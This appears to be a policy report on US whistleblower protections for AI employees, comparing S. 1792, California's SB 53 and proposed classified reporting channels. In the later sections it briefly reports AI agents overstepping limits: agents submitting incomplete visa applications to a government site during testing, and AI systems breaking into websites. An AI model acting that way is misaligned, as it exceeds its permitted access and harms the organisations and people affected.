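LawAI, a legal research organisation, supports new legislation in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, but shares Bullock and Arnold's worry that too broad a law could expose trade secrets to competitors. It adds that publishing a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. S. 1792 avoids most of this risk because it does not protect reports to competitors or the public. But it does not limit how much an employee may send or require her to use a secure channel. She could email working attack code to a congressional office when a one-page description would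 be enough. LawAI favours an official reporting process partly because it would handle sensitive information more securely.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's authors have the opposite worry, that the bill protects too little. Besides covering outside evaluators and deleting the response requirement, they propose several other changes:

- **State law.** A report that a company has broken a state AI law would count. Under the current text, an engineer who reports only a violation of California's AI safety law has not reported an "AI violation".
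- **Equity.** The remedies would expressly include shares and similar compensation. Courts disagree about unvested equity, which can be worth more to a senior AI employee than her salary.
- **Timing.** A court would presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proved otherwise.
- **Immigration.** The ban on retaliation would cover an employee's visa status.
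- **Penalties.** The Labor Secretary could fine a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation.
- **Public disclosure.** An employee could go public if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if a serious danger was imminent.

The presumption about timing would matter in cases like one that Sayidali and colleagues describe. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If she had made a protected report, the presumption would have required OpenAI to prove its explanation. An employee who expected to lose her job could make a report to gain the same advantage, but a company with good records could still rebut the presumption, so this seems an acceptable risk.

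Large fines are harder to justify as a first step. One per cent of revenue could be hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading developer, which would give companies a strong reason to fight every case, even when an employee who needs her salary might prefer a quick settlement.

The public disclosure proposal resembles what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for, and neither would help someone whose evidence was classified.

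### What California already protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since 1 January 2026. It is narrower than S. 1792 in most respects.

| | S. 1792 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2026 | Pending | In force |
| Who can report | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
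| Dangers that count | A substantial and specific danger to which there has been no appropriate response | A specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk |
| Violations that count | AI-related violations of federal law | Violations of SB 53's own rules for frontier developers |
| Outside recipients | The US Attorney General, regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and Congress | California's Attorney General and federal authorities |

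The limit on who can report excludes many people who might notice a danger. It would cover a safety team member who tests models for catastrophic risks, but probably not a salesman who learns that a customer has found a way around the safeguards.

A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of the ways the law lists. These include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The water-plant engineer might therefore lose her protection if the danger came from a hacker directing the model step by step, even if thousands of people could die.

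An earlier draft of SB 53 had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. LawAI criticised that draft using the example of a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The final law has a lower threshold but still seems not to cover this danger. An employee might have protection if the developer had also broken one of SB 53's rules, for example by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

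SB 53 has one useful feature that S. 1792 lacks. It requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and to send each complainant monthly updates on the investigation, so an employee who hears nothing for two months will at least know that something has gone wrong.

Other state laws fill part of the gap. LawAI considers California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, the most important existing protection for frontier AI employees. It covers workers at any company who report a violation of federal, state or local law to the government or internally. Illinois also protects employees who report activity by their employer that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so its law may better protect those who report dangers that are legal.

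### The other federal proposals

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those in S. 1792. They praise the amendment for covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies, but S. 1792 already does both. The amendment's main advantage was political, because Congress has to pass a defence bill but may never vote on a separate whistleblower bill.

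If the amendment also protects only lawful acts, it has the same weakness with classified information. That gap would be awkward in a defence law, because employees working on AI for defence projects are among the most likely to learn classified test results.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, contains its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals and say the House draft shares its strengths only "to an extent". The draft would also freeze state AI laws for three years. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If the freeze applied to SB 53's whistleblower section, Californian employees could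 lose a working protection in exchange for a new federal one.

It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would protect whistleblowers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers.

That could weaken SB 53 even if the whistleblower section survived. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of its transparency rules, so they would have less to report if federal law displaced those rules. If Congress passed both bills, S. 1792 could protect employees who report violations of the new federal transparency rules, because those would count as AI violations. Obernolte has co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, so at least one member of Congress supports both proposals.

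The FRONTIER Act may also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws and might proceed without Obernolte.

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Any single senator can block this shortcut, as CBS News explains in *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. It is unclear who objected or why.

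*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One was probably Senator John Kennedy's bill to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected to it because he wanted Congress to understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. The other may have been Grassley's whistleblower bill. Paul's argument would carry less weight against that bill, because a whistleblower law does not require companies to change their models.

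It is also unclear whether the final defence bill will include the whistleblower amendment, since filing an amendment does not guarantee its inclusion. Congress was still negotiating the bill at the start of December, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions on chip exports. Negotiators could add the whistleblower protections too.

If neither route succeeds before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, S. 1792 will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Senator Bernie Sanders is likely to lead the committee responsible for the bill, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Senate Democrats have promised quick action on AI, but the priorities WFTV lists are data centres, safety standards, monitoring and research, and do not include whistleblowers.

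## Proposals for a cleared channel for AI employees

Senator Grassley's bill would protect an AI employee's job, but she would still have to find an official cleared to hear classified evidence. Researchers have published several designs for channels to receive sensitive reports, but the designs cover different kinds of secrets, so each solves only part of her problem.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes closest to the intelligence model. It assumes that the US government has taken control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Much of the work in such a project would presumably be classified. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes an office for people who report violations of AI regulations, but none of its ten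 recommendations deals with classified evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check a country's compliance with an AI agreement without learning the secrets of its models.

Coordinated disclosure, proposed in 2024, would create a single government office to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities. Its supporters treat those reports as sensitive but do not assume they are classified.

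### Where a report should go

Coordinated disclosure adapts the way security researchers report software flaws. Suppose a tester finds that a model can help an amateur design a virus. She would tell a government coordinator, who would check the report and pass it to the agencies best able to prepare for the danger. Developers would have a new legal duty to report, and employees and outside researchers could report too.

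When the idea appeared, an order by President Biden required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their plans and the results of some safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order did not require companies to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His June 2026 order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which would be of little use for reporting concerns about biological viruses.

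In October 2026 the administration began considering a broader measure that would require developers to report incidents. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said a new AI task force was considering it, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. As an example of an incident, he cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

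A duty of this kind would fall on companies, so an employee whose managers decided to say nothing would still need her own channel. But the duty would strengthen her position, because a company that hid an incident would be breaking the law. Many whistleblower protections, including the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets, cover only reports of illegality.

LawAI wants reports to go to an agency that already has experience handling AI security information. In 2025 it suggested the Commerce Department's export bureau, if some version of the reporting duties Biden introduced survived. The bureau has relevant expertise, but after its action against Anthropic, an employee who only wants her company to fix a flaw might hesitate to report to it.

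An intelligence inspector general is the better first recipient for classified evidence, because the 2024 provision already lets anyone lawfully take classified information there. But most investigators of waste and reprisal would struggle to judge a test of a frontier model, so they would need their own technical staff or help from a second office.

### What 30 earlier cases suggest

Beri and Baker wanted to know what makes people report wrongdoing and what stops them. They chose 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence, which accounts for a fifth of the sample. They usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 categories of information.

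At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 26 seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation; the exact number is unknown because the sources were not always clear. At least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report. This suggests that a new channel should protect complainants' jobs and also tell them what happens to their reports.

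The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people who reported successfully, so it cannot show what would have persuaded those who stayed silent. It also favours famous cases. Only four people in it sought anonymity, but the true share is probably higher because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. Two of the four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, had leaked classified material, and both lost their anonymity.

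Thirty cases are too few to give reliable percentages for AI employees, and all of them predate ChatGPT. The broad finding about retaliation is still believable because it fits what happened to many of the intelligence whistleblowers. The list probably overstates how often retaliation happens, since it covers notable cases and would miss a quiet complaint that a manager handled fairly.

Some of the recommendations would work badly for classified reports. Beri and Baker suggest paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine, as the SEC does with awards of 10 to 30 per cent. If a company lawfully releases a dangerous model, there is no fine to share. They also suggest an anonymous online platform. An employee could not lawfully type a classified test result into an ordinary website, though she could use the site to request an appointment.

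The proposal for an advice service is more useful. The service would help people who are distressed or unsure whether they have seen a violation. An employee with classified evidence needs this help more than most, because she cannot describe her problem to a friend, or even to most lawyers.

### Delivering a warning quickly and quietly

In 1959 the US government created CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse. The proposed AI version would let contractors as well as officials write warnings, and the NSA could deliver them to the President and the project's safety teams at the same time.

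The weakness of this arrangement is that the NSA also runs the classified tests of frontier models. If an engineer believed the NSA had misread a result, the agency would control delivery of her warning. An inspector general should therefore be able to send an alert without the NSA's approval.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes requiring technical teams to report at regular intervals, each time they scale up training by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. Employees could then report some findings without having to decide to become whistleblowers.

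A fast channel is less useful to employees who fear being seen using it. Baker and colleagues consider an employee whose government or employer may have cameras in her office and spying software on her computer. Encrypted email would not protect her, so they propose visits to a building that the inspectors have secured. Her employer would have to send relevant employees there regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. All visits could be the same length, so that a long conversation would not give a whistleblower away.

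During a visit, an employee could read her employer's official claims and say whether any were false. She would read them on a supervised computer whose screen neither the inspectors nor her employer's representative could see. The two sides would agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask. She could describe a violation and suggest what to investigate, but she could not hand over models, data or code.

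Baker and colleagues designed these visits for rival states, so they would be excessive for most complaints against American companies. But it seems practical to open a secure office near the main AI developers and have everyone who tests frontier models visit briefly. Because all testers would go, a visit wouldn't reveal who had complained, but the details of a complaint might still identify the employee once the company saw it.

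They would also work less well against a small group that kept its secret from everyone else. Baker and colleagues accept that a determined government might limit knowledge of a violation to loyal employees. A company could do the same with a bad test result.

### Resolving a technical disagreement

Many AI warnings will depend on a judgement that experts dispute, such as whether a simulated attack would work against a real power station. Some government agencies have a "dissent channel" for such disagreements. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only inform managers of a dissenting view from those meant to settle the question, and recommends the second type for AI.

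The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions. In that process, a panel of three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews her concern, and she can appeal its decision. In the AI version, a surrogate could argue the employee's case so that the panel would not learn her name. A similar panel could also help an inspector general decide whether an urgent concern appears credible.

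Legal protection for people who use dissent channels is uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adding these channels to the Whistleblower Protection Act and to the contractor protections that Congress introduced in its defence law for 2013. But the act excludes the NSA, and the contractor protections do not cover intelligence work. If an intelligence agency ran the project, Congress would have to amend the separate intelligence statutes too.

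Hastings-Woodhouse also worries that employees may be unable to prove a "substantial and specific danger", because experts disagree so much about AI risks. One solution would be to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help people with early warnings, but it may be too generous unless it also sets a minimum level of risk, because an employee could argue that almost any criticism of a frontier developer slightly reduces the chance of disaster.

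### Six choices for Congress

No single proposal combines these features with the existing rules for classified complaints. If Congress wanted to combine them, it could make the following choices:

1. The ICIG would receive classified reports from anyone at an AI developer. A separate AI reporting office, with cleared staff and legal authority to question companies, would handle unclassified reports and those that the ICIG referred to it.
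2. A standing group of technical experts would advise both offices. Nobody who had helped to test a model or approve its release could review a complaint about it.
3. The ICIG would keep a list of lawyers with clearances and could give one access to the material in a particular case, so that the lawyer would not have to ask the DNI's office, as the complainant's lawyer did in the Gabbard case.
4. The DNI would have three days to give security guidance. If the guidance did not arrive, the employee could brief the Gang of Eight in a secure room.
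5. Protection would cover people without clearances, including outside evaluators and employees of companies that lend their models to the government without a contract.
6. An employee who suffered reprisal could complain to the Labor Department and then go to court, so that neither her company nor an intelligence agency would have the final decision.

The fourth choice would probably provoke a constitutional dispute, because a default route to Congress would limit the control presidents claim over classified information. Sending late cases to the Gang of Eight is a compromise, since its members already see the most sensitive material.

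Even the cleared lawyers would not be fully independent, because an administration could revoke the clearance of a lawyer it disliked. A long list of cleared lawyers would make it harder to leave every complainant without one.

### One report, day by day

Suppose the engineer in the water-plant example works for a developer that has no government contract but lends its new model to the NSA for testing. She has a clearance, and the NSA has shown her its classified result, which is worse than her company's. On Monday 5 April 2027, her managers confirm that they will release the model on 26 April. The table shows how her complaint would move through a channel built on the six choices. In this example, the channel also has a fast track for dangers with a fixed date, under which the ICIG has seven days to assess credibility and the DNI has two days to forward the complaint.

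| Date in 2027 | What happens | Does this step exist in law? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | The engineer calls an advice line and mentions no classified details. It puts her in touch with a cleared lawyer. | Proposed. |
| 6 April | At a secure office near her company, she tells the ICIG's staff the NSA's result. | The disclosure is lawful now if she follows the security rules. The local office is proposed. |
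| 6 April | She confirms that she wants Congress to receive her complaint. | Proposed for her. Intelligence staff and contractors' employees can already do this with an urgent concern. |
| 7 April | The ICIG sends a short alert to the officials who deal with her company. | The fast alert system is proposed. |
| 8 to 12 April | Three independent experts compare the two tests. Her lawyer answers their questions without giving her name. | Proposed. |
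| 12 April | The ICIG finds the complaint credible and sends it to the DNI. | The step exists for urgent concerns, with a limit of 14 days. The shorter limit is proposed. |
| 14 April | The DNI forwards the complaint to the intelligence committees. | The step exists for urgent concerns, with a limit of seven days. The shorter limit is proposed. |
| 15 April | She briefs the committees in a secure room, following guidance that she requested on 12 April. | The three-day deadline and her right to give a briefing after the complaint has been forwarded are proposed. |
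| 16 April | The committees ask the company to delay the release. | They can ask now, but cannot order a delay. |
| 3 May | The company dismisses her. | No federal whistleblower law clearly prohibits this. Grassley's bill would, if her report counted as a lawful act to a listed recipient. |
| 10 May | She complains to the Labor Department. | Proposed in Grassley's bill. |
| 6 November | If the department has not made a final decision, she can sue. | Proposed in Grassley's bill. |

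The fast track matters because the existing time limits are too slow for this case. Even if her company had an intelligence contract and her complaint qualified as an urgent concern, the ICIG could take until 19 April and the DNI until 26 April, so the committees might not receive the complaint until the day of the release. Under the fast track, as the table shows, they receive it 12 days earlier.

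Those 12 days might not be enough, because nobody in the channel can order a private company to wait. The Commerce Department might be able to restrict the model under export law, as it did with Anthropic's, but its authority to control remote access is doubtful.

Hastings-Woodhouse's government-run project would give employees much more power. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power and suggests quick reviews of pause requests as an alternative. A private company could adopt either rule for its own releases, but the government could not create either just by setting up a reporting channel.

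### Inspectors general and private companies

Critics of the intelligence model could reasonably object that inspectors general investigate the government. The Office of Legal Counsel used this argument in 2019 to narrow the ICIG's role, and it applies more strongly to an AI developer than it did to a president. The ICIG could investigate whether the NSA ran the water-plant test properly or hid the result, but under this objection it could not judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

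The design also needs an AI reporting office to investigate the company. The ICIG would provide cleared staff and a lawful place to talk. Congress would have to make both offices subject to the ban on revealing a complainant's identity, or a referral could expose her.

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the new AI task force, said the task force was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors could report security findings to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance. Auditors could also receive employees' concerns, but employees should not have to rely on them alone, because a company that pays its auditors might be able to influence them.

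### Overseers who favour the programme

The telephone-records case shows that a complaint can achieve little when its recipients have already approved the programme. An ICIG complaint about AI must pass through an official who now also has a leading role in setting AI policy.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. The task force coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton had been director of national intelligence for only two months (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). By mid-October the task force was telling AI developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

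The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter covers standards for advanced models, civil liberties, and the possible effects of excessive regulation. It also covers whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, objected that the task force had no lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

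Clayton has taken a public position on some questions an AI whistleblower might raise. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September he rejected calls to pause AI development, saying that other countries would continue. He also told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, has also warned against a general slowdown. His agency proposed the broad secrecy agreement for federal employees in May 2026.

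None of this shows that Clayton would suppress a complaint. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, and Beri and Baker use its whistleblower programme as a model. He has also said that developers are responsible when their AI systems break into websites, and that officials told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by its agents. His having both jobs is even an advantage in one respect, because a warning sent to the DNI would reach someone who can coordinate a response across the government.

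His two roles still conflict. Suppose the task force sees the NSA's water-plant result and decides not to ask the company for a delay. If the engineer complains to the ICIG, the existing procedure would send her complaint to the person who led that decision. He would also control her security guidance and could halt an ICIG investigation, and her complaint could not bypass him under the ICIG's statute.

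It is also unclear whether a complaint about the task force would qualify as an urgent concern. The task force deals with consumers, companies and domestic infrastructure, so the Office of Legal Counsel could argue that its work is not an "intelligence activity", even though the DNI leads it. The ICIG would decide, but works under Clayton's supervision and might be reluctant to adopt a broad interpretation that helped Clayton's critics.

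Congress could require the ICIG to send complaints about AI policy to the intelligence committees and the DNI at the same time, so that the DNI would be warned but would not control the complaint. An official with no part in AI policy would issue the security guidance. The President could still claim executive privilege, but would have to do so openly.

This would not help if the committees also favoured the programme. Review by independent experts is the best available remedy, since a written finding that officials misread a test is harder to dismiss than one employee's opinion. Even so, elected officials can understand a danger and still accept it. A whistleblowing channel should make sure they know about the risk, but it cannot give the employee a veto over their decision.

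### Staff from other countries

AI developers employ many foreign nationals, who can rarely get a US security clearance. A channel open only to cleared staff would exclude most of them, even though one of them may be the only person who understands a dangerous result.

An AI company employee does not need a clearance to give the government information it lacks. The 2024 provision covers her if her evidence is classified, and the export rules should not prevent her from describing her own work to an American official in Washington.

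The harder problem is that the officials may be unable to answer her fully. They could not show her the NSA's result and ask why it differed from hers. But they could ask questions that revealed nothing classified, much as Baker and colleagues' inspectors would keep to an agreed list, and the technical panel could then compare the results itself.

A foreign employee who loses her job may also lose her right to stay in the country. Beri and Baker suggest offering whistleblowers from abroad S visas, which the United States grants to some foreigners who help law enforcement. These visas could also help someone already working in California, but one that arrived months after her dismissal would be of little use. A temporary right to remain while officials considered her case would protect her better.

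### Warnings the public never hears

A cleared channel could let officials keep a public danger secret. If an engineer reported that a model could disable water plants and the congressional committees did nothing, the people who rely on those plants would not know about the warning. Even though she had used the channel as Congress intended, the engineer could not then take the classified result to a newspaper.

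The channel should restrict only information that needs restricting, and leave the employee free to report her company's unclassified result elsewhere. For classified reports, Congress could require the ICIG to publish a short unclassified summary within 30 days, or explain to the committees why even a summary would cause damage. A sentence such as "a frontier model defeated its safeguards in a test on essential infrastructure" would warn the public without helping an attacker.

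The ICIG could also publish yearly figures on how many AI complaints it received, how many the experts supported, and how long each stage took. This would let employees judge the channel before they had to rely on it.

These measures only reduce the problem. Officials could still refuse to release a summary, which would leave worried members of Congress as constrained as Senators Wyden and Udall were. Beri and Baker's cases suggest that some employees would then report elsewhere. Half of their whistleblowers first reported to someone outside their organisation, and by their final report at least 83 per cent had reported externally. An official channel that repeatedly ignored valid warnings could therefore encourage leaks.

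### A reason to classify more

Once the government has a secure office for AI complaints, officials might find it convenient to treat everything it receives as classified. A company might welcome this, because a classified complaint would be harder for journalists and customers to discover. An engineer could submit an ordinary company document and then learn that she may no longer discuss it.

Executive Order 13526 generally does not let officials classify a private company's own information. But they could argue that a statement written for an inspector general was produced for the government, and the inspector general's own analysis would plainly be produced by the government.

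Congress could prevent much of this by stating that filing a complaint does not change the classification status of the information in it. The ICIG's staff would record which parts were already classified when the complaint arrived, and the employee could keep using the unclassified parts elsewhere. An agency that later wanted to classify something in a complaint would have to give the ICIG a written reason within a few days.

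A president could order agencies to classify more AI research even without a whistleblowing channel. The government already runs classified tests, so AI employees are likely to encounter classified information whether or not Congress gives them somewhere to report it.
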